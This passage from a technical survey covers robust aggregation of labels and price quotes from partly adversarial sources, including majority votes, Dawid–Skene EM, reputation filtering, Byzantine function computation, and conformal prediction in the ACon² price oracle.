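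Small samples are much less safe when more of the pool is malicious. If a third of the annotators are malicious, they form a majority of the seven about 17% of the time. Chakka and colleagues also select committees at random, and allow for just under a third of nodes to be corrupt. They find that the risk becomes very small in a system of a few hundred nodes. Their calculation assumes that the adversary corrupts nodes before the protocol begins. If an adversary can wait to see which sources the learner picked and then bribe those, the share of manipulated sources in the original pool is irrelevant.

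An attacker's budget may be an unreliable basis for estimating the number of manipulated sources. Park and colleagues consider an adversary whose limited supply of tokens restricts how far it can move prices. They point out that this budget is hard to estimate and that a wrong estimate could make the consensus set incorrect.

### Missing reports

Sources also go offline, and the learner cannot tell whether an attacker is responsible. Chakka et al. and Park et al. both count an unresponsive source as corrupt.

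The learner must keep its planned threshold when a source goes offline. With K = 5 and β = 2, a label needs three votes. Suppose one honest source goes offline and the adversary controls two of the remaining four. If the learner recalculates the default for four sources, the threshold falls to two, and the adversary's two votes are enough to insert a false label. If the learner keeps the threshold at three, the adversary cannot insert a false label, although the right label also fails because only two honest sources remain.

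Counting silent sources as manipulated is stricter than necessary if the practitioner can bound the number of each separately. Suppose that at most b sources are manipulated, at most c honest sources are silent, and the remaining honest sources are right. The right label gets at least K − b − c votes, and a false label gets at most b, because a silent source cannot vote for it. The right label therefore always gets the most votes if K > 2b + c. Counting silent sources as manipulated would require K > 2(b + c). With one manipulated source and two silent ones, that means seven sources instead of five. The bound c must also cover honest sources that an attacker knocks offline.

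In Lamport and colleagues' algorithm, lieutenants who receive no order retreat by default, because they have to do something. A learner should not fill in a missing report with a default label or the source's last known price, because either would count as a vote the source never cast.

### Counting points of compromise

β should reflect how many sources an adversary can capture at once, and a single bribe can capture several. Suppose nine annotators label photographs, five of whom work for one vendor while the other four are unrelated freelancers. Someone who bribes the vendor's manager controls five of the nine votes, so a learner that sets β = 2 by treating each annotator as independent is not protected against this attack.

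The simplest remedy is to give the vendor one vote. The learner then has five sources and can set β = 2, which covers a corrupt vendor and one corrupt freelancer at the same time.

This is harder when dependencies overlap, such as when some of the vendor's staff share a labelling tool with some of the freelancers. The practitioner can instead list every group of annotators that might be manipulated together, and accept a label only if one listed group contains every annotator who did not vote for it. The ordinary threshold is the special case where the list contains every group of at most β sources.

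Suppose the list of groups that could be corrupt contains the vendor's five staff, as one group, and every pair of the four freelancers. If all the staff report "dog" and all the freelancers report "cat", the learner accepts "cat", even though it has fewer votes, because the five who disagree could all be corrupt. It rejects "dog" because no listed group contains all four freelancers. The method can return the right single label if honest annotators do not err and no two listed groups together include everyone. If two groups did, one could report "cat" and everyone else "dog", and the reports would not show which side was corrupt.

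Data can also be manipulated between the source and the learner. Chakka and colleagues note that most data sources do not sign their data, so a corrupt node can misreport the price an honest exchange quoted. A learner that receives all its prices through one unsigned feed has a single point of compromise, however many exchanges the feed covers.

Arbitrage can also spread an attack from one market to another, as it did after the INV manipulation. Twenty seconds after that attack, ACon² with three sources and β = 1 returned an interval from 5.03 to 5.11, far below the price before the attack. The adversary had in effect moved prices on two exchanges by trading on one, so a learner would have needed β = 2 and at least five exchanges to withstand the attack.

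### When the learner knows how honest reports are related

A learner can sometimes recover the truth even when most of its sources are malicious, if it knows how honest reports should relate to each other. *Byzantine Distributed Function Computation* (Anilkumar, Sangwan et al., 2025) gives the conditions under which this is possible. In its model, k sources each observe a long sequence of values, and at most s of the sources are malicious. The learner knows how often each combination of true values occurs (their joint distribution), and may also have observations of its own.

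The learner's goal is to compute a function of the true observations, such as the label they indicate. With high probability, it must either compute the function with a vanishing fraction of errors or correctly identify a malicious source. If it identifies one, it can remove that source and repeat with k − 1 sources, of which at most s − 1 are malicious.

Even a single untrusted source can be useful under these conditions. Suppose a weather station reports sun, cloud or rain each day, and the learner has a rain gauge that is only somewhat more likely to be wet on rainy days than on dry ones. The gauge can't reliably show whether it rained on any one day, but if the station often misreports rain, its reports will match the gauge less well over many days than they should. The station can swap sun and cloud undetected, as long as it reports each as often as it occurs, because the gauge is equally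 likely to be wet on sunny and cloudy days. The learner can therefore recover which days were rainy, but not which dry days were sunny.

The learner considers every group of at most s sources that might be malicious. A group is a possible explanation if its members could have produced the observed reports by altering only what they themselves saw. If all the possible explanations share a member, the learner names that source. If they don't, it can't safely accuse anyone, so it has to compute the function. Anilkumar and colleagues call a function *s-viable* if, whenever the possible explanations share no member, its value is the same under all of them. They prove that the learner can recover a function in this way if and only if it is s-viable. The proof that s-viability is necessary uses indistinguishable worlds, like the argument about the cat and the dog.

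Knowing the joint distribution of the sources' reports is not enough by itself. Suppose two sources watch the same fair coin, one of them may be malicious, and the learner cannot see the tosses. If their reports are unrelated, either source could have invented its own, and the learner cannot tell which source reported the real tosses.

Anilkumar and colleagues give an example in which the learner succeeds even though two of the three sources may be malicious. In each round, source 1 sees a random bit. Half the time, the learner and the other two sources see it too. The rest of the time, the learner and either source 2 or source 3, chosen at random, see a blank, and the remaining source sees the bit.

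Suppose sources 1 and 2 collude. Source 1 risks exposure if it lies when the learner can see the bit, and the two sources can't be sure that the learner sees a blank unless source 2 sees one too. If source 1 lies only when they are sure, source 3 contradicts it mostly when source 2 reports a blank. Collusion between sources 1 and 2 or between sources 2 and 3 could produce that pattern, so the learner can identify source 2 as a colluder. The same reasoning exposes source 3 if it colludes with source 1. If sources 2 and 3 collude, source 1 is honest and its reports are correct.

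The theorem also holds if the practitioner replaces the number s with a list of groups that could be manipulated together, such as the vendor's staff. But besides a limit on manipulation, it requires the learner to know the joint distribution, and an adversary who is active while the learner estimates that distribution could distort the estimate. It also assumes that the malicious group stays the same throughout the sequence and knows only what its own members observe, whereas a β-Byzantine adversary can change targets at every step. Even when the learner succeeds, it may be wrong in a small fraction of rounds, which could include the most important one.

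A practitioner can use linear programming to check whether a function is s-viable, but only when there are few sources. Anilkumar and colleagues' bound on the computing time grows exponentially with s times the number of ways to choose s of the k sources. That product is 6 when two of three sources may be malicious, and 1,260 when five of ten may be.

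## Combining single labels by votes and estimated reliability

When each source gives one label per item, the learner can count the labels equally or give more weight to sources that seem more reliable. Equal counting works even when there is only one item. Weighting makes better use of good sources, but the learner must estimate reliability from labels that an adversary can manipulate.

### Majority votes and medians under attack

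Suppose again that nine sources answer a yes-or-no question. Each honest source is independently wrong 10% of the time, and the adversary's β sources are always wrong. The right answer wins only if at least five honest sources vote for it.

| Manipulated sources (β) | Honest votes needed | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 88.6% |
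| 4 | 5 of 5 | 59.0% |

The first two manipulated sources do little harm because the honest sources still have more votes than they need to win. With four manipulated sources, one mistake by an honest source is enough to change the result.

The stricter threshold of K − β votes leaves more items without a label. With β = 2, a label needs seven of the nine votes. The learner accepts the right label 48% of the time and a wrong one only about 0.02% of the time, and otherwise gives no answer. This threshold suits a learner that can pass difficult items to an expert, but a majority vote works better for one that must always answer.

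With more than two categories, the adversary does best to put all its votes on one wrong label. The right label may still win with fewer than half the votes if the honest sources' mistakes are spread over different wrong labels. Kim and colleagues found that language models often give the same wrong answers as each other, so this protection is weaker when they are the sources.

The median is the counterpart of the majority vote for numbers. Suppose seven honest thermometers read 19.4, 19.7, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.8 degrees, with a median of 20.0. An adversary who adds two thermometers can raise the median only to 20.2 or lower it only to 19.9, however extreme the false readings are.

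When K is odd, the adversary can move the median by at most β/2 places in the ordered list of honest readings. The resulting change in degrees depends on how much the honest readings differ. With four manipulated thermometers out of nine, the adversary can move the median to the highest or lowest of the five honest readings, but no further.

### Estimating reliability with the Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives a careful annotator and a careless one the same influence. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to tell them apart, and much crowdsourcing research still builds on it. Their model describes each source m by a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities h_m(k | c) that the source reports label k when the true label is c. For example, an annotator might recognise 95% of cats but mistake 30% of dogs for cats. The model assumes that these probabilities are the same for every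 item with a given true label, and that sources err independently given that label.

If the learner knew the confusion matrices and the share π_c of items with each true label c, it would choose the label c that maximises

log π_c + Σ_m log h_m(g_m | c),

where g_m is the label from source m.

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) analyses both the general model and a simpler version, the *one-coin model*. In the simpler version, each source is right with a single probability p, whatever the true label, and otherwise picks a wrong label at random. The learner estimates only one number per source, so it needs fewer items. For yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each source has weight log(p/(1 − p)). A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the combined weight of five sources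 that are each right 60% of the time.

The learner doesn't know these probabilities, and it has no true labels from which to measure them. Dawid and Skene's solution was *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the sources:

1. Start from the votes. If six of nine sources say "cat", treat the item as a cat with probability 67%.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth and estimate each source's confusion matrix. The estimate of h_m(k | c) is the share of items with label c, counted by probability, that source m labelled k. The average probability of label c across all items gives π_c.
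3. Recompute the label probabilities for every item. For each label c, multiply π_c by h_m(g_m | c) for every source that labelled the item, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

EM easily defeats the adversary in the example with nine sources. The two manipulated sources always give the wrong answer, so they agree with the initial majority only 2.6% of the time. EM gives them negative weights and treats each "no" from them as strong evidence for "yes", so an adversary that always lies helps a learner that uses EM.

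### How colluding sources gain influence

A better strategy for the adversary is to make its sources agree with each other and be right part of the time. Suppose three honest sources are each right 70% of the time, and two colluding sources always give the same answer, which is right on a random half of the items. The majority vote of the five is right about 66% of the time.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose EM starts by treating the majority answers as true. The two colluders start with two of the three votes they need, so they match the majority on about 82% of items, while each honest source matches it on about 69%. This gives each colluder a weight of about 1.48 and each honest source about 0.78. The colluders' combined weight is 2.97, more than the 2.33 of all three honest sources, so the colluders decide every item. In the next round, EM estimates that the colluders are always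 right and that the honest sources are no better than chance. The final labels are right only 50% of the time, which is worse than the simple majority.

EM goes wrong when sources collude because it assumes that they err independently. Under that assumption, the most likely explanation for two sources that always agree is that both are always right. More data does not correct this error, because the colluders keep agreeing.

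*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) reports this effect in simulations with 60 annotators and three categories. The adversaries agreed on a wrong label for half the items and answered the rest correctly. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene estimation quickly fell to about 50%. The accuracy of majority voting fell more slowly and remained higher until half the annotators were adversaries.

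Sources can make the same errors even without an adversary. EM would treat the shared mistakes of the Google and Writer models described earlier as evidence that both were accurate. A learner that labels data with a panel of models should therefore look for pairs that share mistakes before it estimates weights.

### Penalising sources that disagree

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2014) proposed removing suspicious sources before combining the labels. The method applies to yes-or-no questions and uses only the items on which sources disagree.

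In the *soft* version, the sources that gave the same answer to an item share a penalty of 1. If six say "yes" and three say "no", each of the six gets 1/6 and each of the three gets 1/3. A source's score is its average penalty over the disputed items it labelled. In the example with nine sources and two constant liars, each liar averages about 0.40 and each honest source about 0.17.

Jagabathula and colleagues prove that when there are no adversaries and the workload is even, more reliable sources get lower penalties as the number of labels per item grows. They also analyse the case where adversaries always answer "yes" and half the true answers are "yes". In that case, a perfectly reliable honest source gets a lower penalty than an adversary only if the honest share of sources exceeds 1/(1 + μ), where μ is the honest sources' average accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect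 accuracy scores 1. If honest sources are right 90% of the time on average, μ is 0.8 and the honest share must exceed about 56%.

Colluders can manipulate soft penalties by repeatedly contradicting one honest source. The *hard* version is meant to prevent this by penalising only one source on each side of each disputed item, chosen to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. An adversary who disputes many items has few allies to share the penalties with. The learner can then label each disputed item with the answer of whichever of its two penalised sources has fewer penalties in total.

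This rule provably limits the damage, but the limit can be weak. Suppose seven honest sources correctly label all 700 items and the adversary controls two more sources, A and B. Source A labels 601 items, all wrongly, and source B labels only the other 99, also wrongly. Every item is disputed, so the seven honest sources share 700 penalties and get 100 each. Source A gets 601, but B gets only 99, fewer than any honest source, so the learner accepts all 99 of B's wrong labels. A majority vote would have rejected all 99 by seven votes to one.

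Removing the worst source and recalculating, as Jagabathula and colleagues did in their experiments, defeats this attack. Once A is gone, only B's 99 items are disputed. The honest sources get about 14 penalties each while B gets 99, so the learner removes B next.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on every rule that ignores the names of sources and items. If k or fewer honest sources provide all the honest labels for some group of items, k adversaries can imitate those sources with opposite answers, and for some combination of true labels the learner gets at least half the group wrong. For example, if only one honest annotator labels a group of 200 photographs, a single adversary can make the learner mislabel at least 100 of them. The bound no longer applies when every item has more than k honest labels. When only a few people label each photograph, the requirement of more than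 2β sources therefore applies to every photograph separately.

In experiments on five crowdsourced datasets, removing sources with the hard penalty improved majority voting by 2.5% on average and EM by 3%. These figures overstate the gain to expect in practice, because Jagabathula and colleagues report the best result from removing up to ten sources, and a practitioner without the true labels couldn't know how many to remove. Removal made EM less accurate in simulations where the adversaries always lied and labelled many items, since EM had been learning from their reversed answers.

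### Solving for error rates from pairwise agreement

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, estimate how often each source errs from how often pairs of sources agree. For yes-or-no questions, if sources j and k have average error rates ε_j and ε_k, they agree with probability

1 − ε_j − ε_k + 2ε_jε_k + 2c_jk.

The *covariance* c_jk measures how much the chances of error of sources j and k rise and fall together from item to item. It is zero if either source follows the one-coin model, because that source's chance of error is the same for every item.

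If three sources all follow this model, their three agreement rates are enough to find their error rates. Write s_j = 1 − 2ε_j and a_jk for the rate at which j and k agree. Then 2a_jk − 1 = s_js_k, and so

s_1² = (2a_12 − 1)(2a_13 − 1)/(2a_23 − 1).

Suppose seven honest sources are each wrong 10% of the time, and two colluders always agree with each other but are right only half the time. Honest sources agree with one another on 82% of items, so any three of them give s² = 0.64, where s is 1 minus twice the error rate. This gives s = 0.8 and an error rate of 10%. Each honest source agrees with each colluder on 50% of items, which gives the colluders an error rate of 50%. Two independent sources with that error rate would agree on half the items, but the colluders agree on all of them, so the covariance of their errors is 0.25 instead of 0, which reveals the collusion.

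The learner cannot identify three suitable sources in advance, so it tries many triples. For each triple, it calculates every source's error rate and covariances as if those three followed the one-coin model. It keeps the triple for which enough sources have covariances close to zero. Trying every triple is slow when there are many sources, but at least one in eight consists entirely of suitable sources, so 35 random triples include one of these with 99% probability. The learner can then take a weighted vote using only the sources that appear to follow the model.

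The method requires at least K/2 + 2 of the K sources to follow the one-coin model with error rates below one half. With nine sources, seven must meet this condition, so the method tolerates two adversaries. It tolerates none with five sources. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that requiring only K/2 would not be enough, because the sources could split into two equal groups, either of which could appear honest while the other appeared to collude.

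If the measured agreement rates are all within a small distance b of the true ones, the estimated error rates are within a constant times b^(1/4) of the truth. Halving this bound requires b to be 16 times smaller, which takes about 256 times as many items. The guarantee is therefore too weak to rely on with a few hundred items, though the estimates may be much better in practice.

Honest sources may also fail the one-coin requirement. In the earlier example of blurred photographs, two honest annotators are always right about clear pictures and guess on blurred ones. Their covariance is 0.0625 even though they are not colluding. If most honest sources find the same items difficult, too few of them will fit the model.

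### Discarding extreme estimates of skill

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) allows for pairs of sources that have labeled no items in common. A source's skill s is its one-coin accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. After a similar rescaling, the expected agreement between two honest sources i and j is s_i s_j. These products form a *rank-one matrix*, in which one list of numbers determines every entry. An adversary can corrupt all the entries in its own row and column.

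The M-MSR algorithm repeatedly estimates each source's skill from the others. If source i's rescaled agreement with source j is 0.64 and the current estimate of j's skill is 0.8, then i's implied skill is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The algorithm computes such a value from each source that shares items with i, discards up to F of the highest and up to F of the lowest, and averages the rest. It then uses the new estimates to update the others. Manipulated agreement rates can imply absurd values, but any that the algorithm keeps lie among the honest ones.

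The learner must choose F, the largest number of adversaries among the sources that share items with any one source. Ma and Olshevsky prove that M-MSR recovers the honest part of the table exactly when the network of comparisons is *(2F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two separate groups, at least one has a member with 2F + 1 or more connections outside its group. Without such connections, a group of honest sources could settle on wrong estimates that support each other.

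This condition is strict even when every pair of sources shares items. If the learner splits the sources into two halves, each source has only about K/2 connections to the other half. So 2F + 1 can be at most about K/2, and the guarantee holds only if adversaries make up no more than about a quarter of the sources. For sparse random networks of K sources, Ma and Olshevsky calculate a tolerable fraction of about 1/(2 log log K). This fraction shrinks very slowly as K grows and is still about 16% for ten billion sources.

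M-MSR performed much better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. Ma and Olshevsky added artificial adversaries to 17 public datasets, and M-MSR made fewer errors on 16 of them than the competing methods available in 2020. On five large datasets, it tolerated adversaries making up about half the sources. However, the researchers chose those adversaries' strategies, while the theorem covers the worst possible strategy. M-MSR was not always the best method on the original data, so protecting against adversaries can reduce accuracy when none have been added.

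### Separating honest sources from adversaries

Traganitis and Giannakis model honest sources with full confusion matrices, so these sources may recognise some labels better than others. They show that, with C categories, the agreement rate between two honest sources is the product of two vectors, one for each source, with C² entries each. The honest sources' lists of agreement rates with all other sources therefore follow a restricted pattern, while colluders' lists usually do not.

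The learner first removes isolated irregularities from the table of agreement rates. It then tries to express each source's list as a combination of a few other sources' lists, and uses these relationships to sort the sources into two groups. The agreement rates alone do not show which group is honest. The learner must either assume that the larger group is honest, or know one honest source and choose that source's group.

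The suspected adversaries may still provide useful information, so the learner keeps their labels. It combines them into one label per item and adds the result as a single source alongside the honest group, regardless of how many suspected adversaries there are. Dawid–Skene estimation then produces the final labels.

With a trusted source, the method can in principle work when most sources are adversaries. It needs more than C² honest sources, where C is the number of categories, so at least 5 for yes-or-no questions, 10 for three categories and 26 for five. Traganitis and Giannakis did not prove that the sorting step succeeds, and left a theoretical analysis for later work. In their simulations, the sorting step failed when adversaries imitated honest sources and corrupted only a small share of the items. The learner then put all the sources in one group and detected no attack.

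### What the learner must know in advance

The methods require different information about the adversaries, and none can determine how many there are from the labels without a further assumption.

| Method | What the learner must supply | Honest sources required |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | More than half, if they never err |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | How many sources to remove | A majority, larger if they often err |
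| Kleindessner and Awasthi | An upper limit below 50% on honest error rates | At least K/2 + 2, all following the one-coin model |
| Ma and Olshevsky | F, the most adversaries compared with any one source | About three-quarters, if every pair shares items |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | One trusted source, or the assumption that most are honest | More than C² |

Most practitioners can more easily justify assuming that most sources are honest than assuming an exact value for F. But the weaker assumption is useful only if honest sources behave as the model predicts.

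If a method estimates reliability from past labels, an adversary can also exploit it by labeling accurately until an important item arrives. Suppose two manipulated sources have been right 99% of the time and seven honest sources 90% of the time. Each manipulated source then has a weight of about 4.6, and each honest source about 2.2. When both manipulated sources lie about an item, the learner gets the right answer only if at least six of the seven honest sources are right, which happens 85% of the time. An unweighted majority would have been right 97.4% of the time.

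A cap on weights limits this attack. If no source can have a weight above 2.2, the vote in this example becomes an ordinary majority again. The learner loses some accuracy when an exceptionally good source is honest, but the adversary gains less from building a reputation.

### Deciding a single item without a track record

A learner with only one item to label can't estimate how reliable each source is. Guo and Kong (2025) ask which rule is best in the worst case in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. They assume that honest sources are all equally accurate, but that their errors may be correlated in any way. The adversaries know the true answer and the honest reports, and can coordinate. They measure a rule's *regret*, which is its average loss minus that of an ideal rule that sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest sources' errors are correlated.

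For yes-or-no questions where the loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth, the best rule is a *truncated mean*. The learner discards β "yes" reports and β "no" reports, then forecasts the share of "yes" among the rest. With nine sources and β = 2, five "yes" and four "no" reports become three and two, giving a forecast of 60%. If either side has two or fewer reports, the learner discards them all and forecasts the other answer with certainty. A learner that must choose one answer does best to pick one of the remaining reports at random.

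Choosing at random protects the learner against honest sources that err together. Suppose the seven honest sources are each wrong 10% of the time, so an item gets 0.7 honest mistakes on average. After the learner discards two reports from each side, each honest mistake adds at most one-fifth to the chance of a wrong answer, so the overall error rate is at most 0.7/5 = 14%, however the mistakes are related. A majority vote fails whenever three honest sources err. In the worst case, honest mistakes always occur in groups of three, and the majority is wrong 0.7/3 = 23% of the time.

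If honest errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time and the random rule about 14%, so the random rule is a good choice only if there is serious reason to expect shared mistakes. Guo and Kong's own test showed no advantage for it. They trained 100 image classifiers on random samples of the same dataset and added adversaries that always opposed the majority. The majority vote and the random truncated rule were both right about 96% of the time.

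The learner must also choose how many reports to discard. In the example, discarding one report from each side raises the worst-case error rate from 14% to 24%. Discarding three from each side raises it only to 17.5%, so overestimating β by one is safer here than underestimating it by one.

The best rule changes if the loss is the squared distance from the truth, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With equally common answers and the same nine sources, the best forecast stays between 14% and 86%, even if all nine agree. To calculate these limits, the learner must know how accurate honest sources are and how common each answer is. Guo and Kong prove that if the learner doesn't know how accurate honest sources are, no rule beats ignoring the reports and forecasting the overall share of "yes" answers, or 50% if that share is also unknown.

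### Bounding a vote's error with a few true labels

A small set of items with known answers can replace assumptions about how errors are related. In *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees*, Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021) use such a set to measure how often each source is wrong on yes-or-no questions, and a much larger set without known answers to measure how often pairs of sources disagree. From both measurements, they calculate the highest error rate a majority vote could have.

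Mazzetto and colleagues prove that if a learner knows only the sources' error rates, and nothing about how the sources are related, no way of combining them guarantees a lower error rate than the best single source. Weighting the sources as if they were independent can do much worse than that source. With nine sources that are each wrong 10% of the time, the weighted vote is in some cases wrong at least 18% of the time.

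The calculation is simple for three sources with the same error rate ε, where each pair disagrees at rate d. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that exactly one, two or three of them are wrong. Adding up the errors gives q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ = 3ε. Two of the three pairs disagree whenever one or two sources are wrong, so 2(q₁ + q₂) = 3d. The majority is wrong with probability q₂ + q₃, and the largest value that these equations allow is

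ε + d/2 if d ≤ ε, and 3(ε − d/2) if d > ε.

| Pairwise disagreement when ε = 10% | Highest possible error of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 13.3% | 10% |
| 18% | 3% |
| 20% | 0% |

Three sources that never disagree are effectively one source. If each source is wrong 10% of the time and each pair disagrees 20% of the time, no two sources are ever wrong together, so the majority is always right. If the sources were independent, each pair would disagree 18% of the time and the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, just under the 3% upper bound for that level of disagreement. The learner can be sure that the vote is at least as accurate as one source only if the pairwise disagreement rate is at least 4ε/3, where ε is each source's error rate.

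With more sources, the learner treats the probability of each combination of right and wrong answers as an unknown. It uses linear programming to find the probabilities that maximise the majority's error while matching the measurements, and this maximum is an upper bound on the error. It can repeat this for different subsets of sources and use the subset with the lowest bound. The number of combinations doubles with each added source, so Mazzetto and colleagues start from small subsets and add two sources at a time while the bound improves.

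They tested this on 45 tasks that required telling two kinds of animal apart. The sources were classifiers trained on other animals to detect attributes such as stripes or flippers. On the nine hardest tasks, the version that used pairwise disagreement was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a Dawid–Skene model that also used the known answers and 55.9% for a plain majority vote. On the easiest tasks, Dawid–Skene was slightly more accurate (99.0% against 98.3%).

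These bounds cover sources that make related mistakes, but they assume that the sources behave the same way on new items as on the test items, whose answers are known. A manipulated source that recognises the test items can answer those correctly and lie elsewhere. The practitioner should therefore mix the test items in with ordinary ones and keep secret which ones they are.

Known answers can also help when there are many adversaries. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers raters who judge the quality of items, where only some raters are reliable and the rest may be adversarial. According to Guo and Kong's summary, someone who personally checks a small number of items can identify almost all the high-quality ones, and the number of checks needed does not grow with the number of raters.

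## Combining sets of labels when the truth is uncertain and changes

Counting votes on single labels works when honest sources can give exactly the same answer, but prices rarely match. If three honest markets quote ether at 1066, 1068 and 1070 dollars, each price gets one vote, and a learner that requires two votes accepts none of them. Taking the median gives 1068 but no range.

Sources can avoid this problem by voting for sets of labels. Suppose each market votes for every price within 5 dollars of its quote. The three intervals run from 1061 to 1071, 1063 to 1073, and 1065 to 1075, so every price from 1063 to 1073 gets at least two votes.

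Sets also help when the labels are categories. An annotator who can't tell whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a fox can vote for both. This gives the wrong label a vote, but an annotator who had to guess might have voted only for the wrong label. Under the K − β rule, the right label is certain to pass only if every honest source votes for it, so a missing honest vote can keep it from passing.

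### From a score to a prediction set

A source that votes for too few labels will often miss the right one, and a source that votes for too many is useless. *Conformal prediction* uses a source's past errors to choose the size of its set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version with three parts:

1. **A score** measures how badly a label fits the source's forecast. For prices, it can be the distance between the label and the forecast.
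2. **A threshold** separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. The source takes n past items that it did not use to build its forecasting model, computes the score of each item's actual label, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. **A set** contains every label for the new item whose score is at or below the threshold.

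The past items are the *calibration data*. Suppose a market's last nine forecasts were wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 dollars. For a miscoverage rate of 10%, the threshold is the ninth-smallest score, 12 dollars. If the next forecast is 1068 dollars, the set runs from 1056 to 1080. For a miscoverage rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 9 dollars, and the set runs from 1059 to 1077.

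This works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten errors. It has a 10% chance of being the largest, which is the only case where the 12-dollar set can miss. The argument holds however accurate the forecasts are. A poor model has larger past errors, so its sets are wider, but they miss no more often.

For categories, a common score is 1 minus the probability the model gives the label. The source needs enough calibration data to set a useful cutoff. With eight past items and a target error rate of 10%, the formula sets the cutoff at the ninth-smallest score, but there are only eight, so the source has to accept every label.

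### Moving the threshold when the data change

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the past and new items are equally likely to arrive in any order. Prices often violate this condition. For example, errors from a calm month are a poor guide to errors in a market crash. An adversary can also violate it by deliberately changing the data.

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès introduced *adaptive* conformal prediction, which corrects the set as new labels arrive. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a simple form in which the threshold q changes after every item:

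q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the label at time t and 0 if it contained the label, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 5 dollars, a miss raises the threshold by 4.50 dollars and a hit lowers it by 0.50. The threshold is stable when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the target rate. If the market becomes more volatile, the set misses more often and widens until misses are rare again.

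This correction works for any sequence of labels, but it controls only the average miss rate over a long period. A source could meet a 10% target with worthless sets by accepting every label nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a constant step size causes the threshold to swing repeatedly between these extremes, even when the data are stable. Steps that shrink over time let the threshold settle, but the source then reacts more slowly to a sudden change.

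### ACon² step by step

ACon² runs an adaptive predictor for each source and combines their sets. At every time step, the learner does the following:

1. It observes the sources' inputs, which for markets are their past prices.
2. It computes each source's prediction set from the source's current score and threshold.
3. It forms the consensus set from the labels that appear in at least K − β of these sets.
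4. It observes the label that each source reports.
5. It updates each source's threshold and score using that source's label.

The last step uses each source's own reports in place of the consensus label, which is why ACon² needs the shared label distribution.

Suppose K = 3, β = 1, and the markets' intervals are 1060 to 1072, 1064 to 1076, and 1062 to 1074, so the consensus set is 1062 to 1074. An adversary then pushes the third market's quote down to 800. The learner records a miss for the third market and moves its next interval toward 800. The first two intervals don't change, so the next consensus set is their overlap, 1064 to 1072.

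The learner has to use the false quote in its update because it cannot identify the quote as false. If the adversary then switches from the third market to the first, the third market's interval may still be near 800 at the next step. Two of the three intervals would then be wrong, even though the adversary never controlled two markets at once.

### What ACon² stores for each source

The learner can use any adaptive method that controls each source's miss rate. Park and colleagues chose components that need little enough computation to run on a blockchain.

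The score comes from a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy observations. For each market, the filter stores an estimate of the price, the uncertainty of that estimate, and two noise levels. One describes how much the price moves between steps, and the other describes how much quotes scatter around it. The filter uses these numbers to predict the next quote as a bell curve. A price's score is the height of the curve at that price, scaled so the peak is 0.5.

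High scores are good here, unlike in the previous examples, so the set contains every price whose score is at or above the threshold. If the curve is centred at 1068 dollars with a standard deviation of 4 dollars, a threshold of 0.05 gives an interval from about 1059 to 1077. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 widens it to about 1056 to 1080. The set contains every price when the threshold is zero and no prices when it is above 0.5.

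After each new quote, the filter moves its estimate part of the way toward the quote. It moves further when the noise level for price changes is high, and less when the noise level for quotes is high. (The formula printed in the ACon² paper has a minus sign that would move the estimate away from the quote, presumably a misprint.) The learner also adjusts both noise levels to make the latest quote more likely under the model. Park and colleagues set a minimum for the noise, because a filter whose noise level for price changes is near zero cannot follow a large change.

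All of the protection against manipulation comes from the vote. The filter provides none, and during the INV attack a single update moved the centre of the manipulated exchange's interval 98% of the way to the false quote. If real prices don't follow a bell curve, the sets may be larger than necessary, but the threshold update still controls how often they miss.

ACon² updates the threshold with *multivalid prediction* (MVP), which Bastani and colleagues published in 2022. MVP divides the possible thresholds into bins, 100 in most of Park and colleagues' experiments. For each bin, it stores how many times the learner has used a threshold from it and a running tally of hits and misses. A hit adds α to the tally and a miss subtracts 1 − α, so a negative tally means thresholds in that bin have missed too often.

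MVP chooses the next threshold by finding two neighbouring bins whose tallies have opposite signs. Suppose the target is 10% and the learner has used each of two bins 100 times. Thresholds just above 0.05 missed 14 times, giving a tally of −4, while those just below 0.05 missed 8 times, giving a tally of +2. The best threshold is probably close to 0.05. MVP picks one side of the boundary at random, with a higher probability for the side whose bin has a tally closer to zero. If every bin has missed too often, MVP sets the threshold to zero and accepts every price.

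These separate tallies address the weakness of an average miss rate. A source that alternated between accepting everything and accepting nothing would have a large negative tally in the bin that accepts nothing, and MVP would move away from it.

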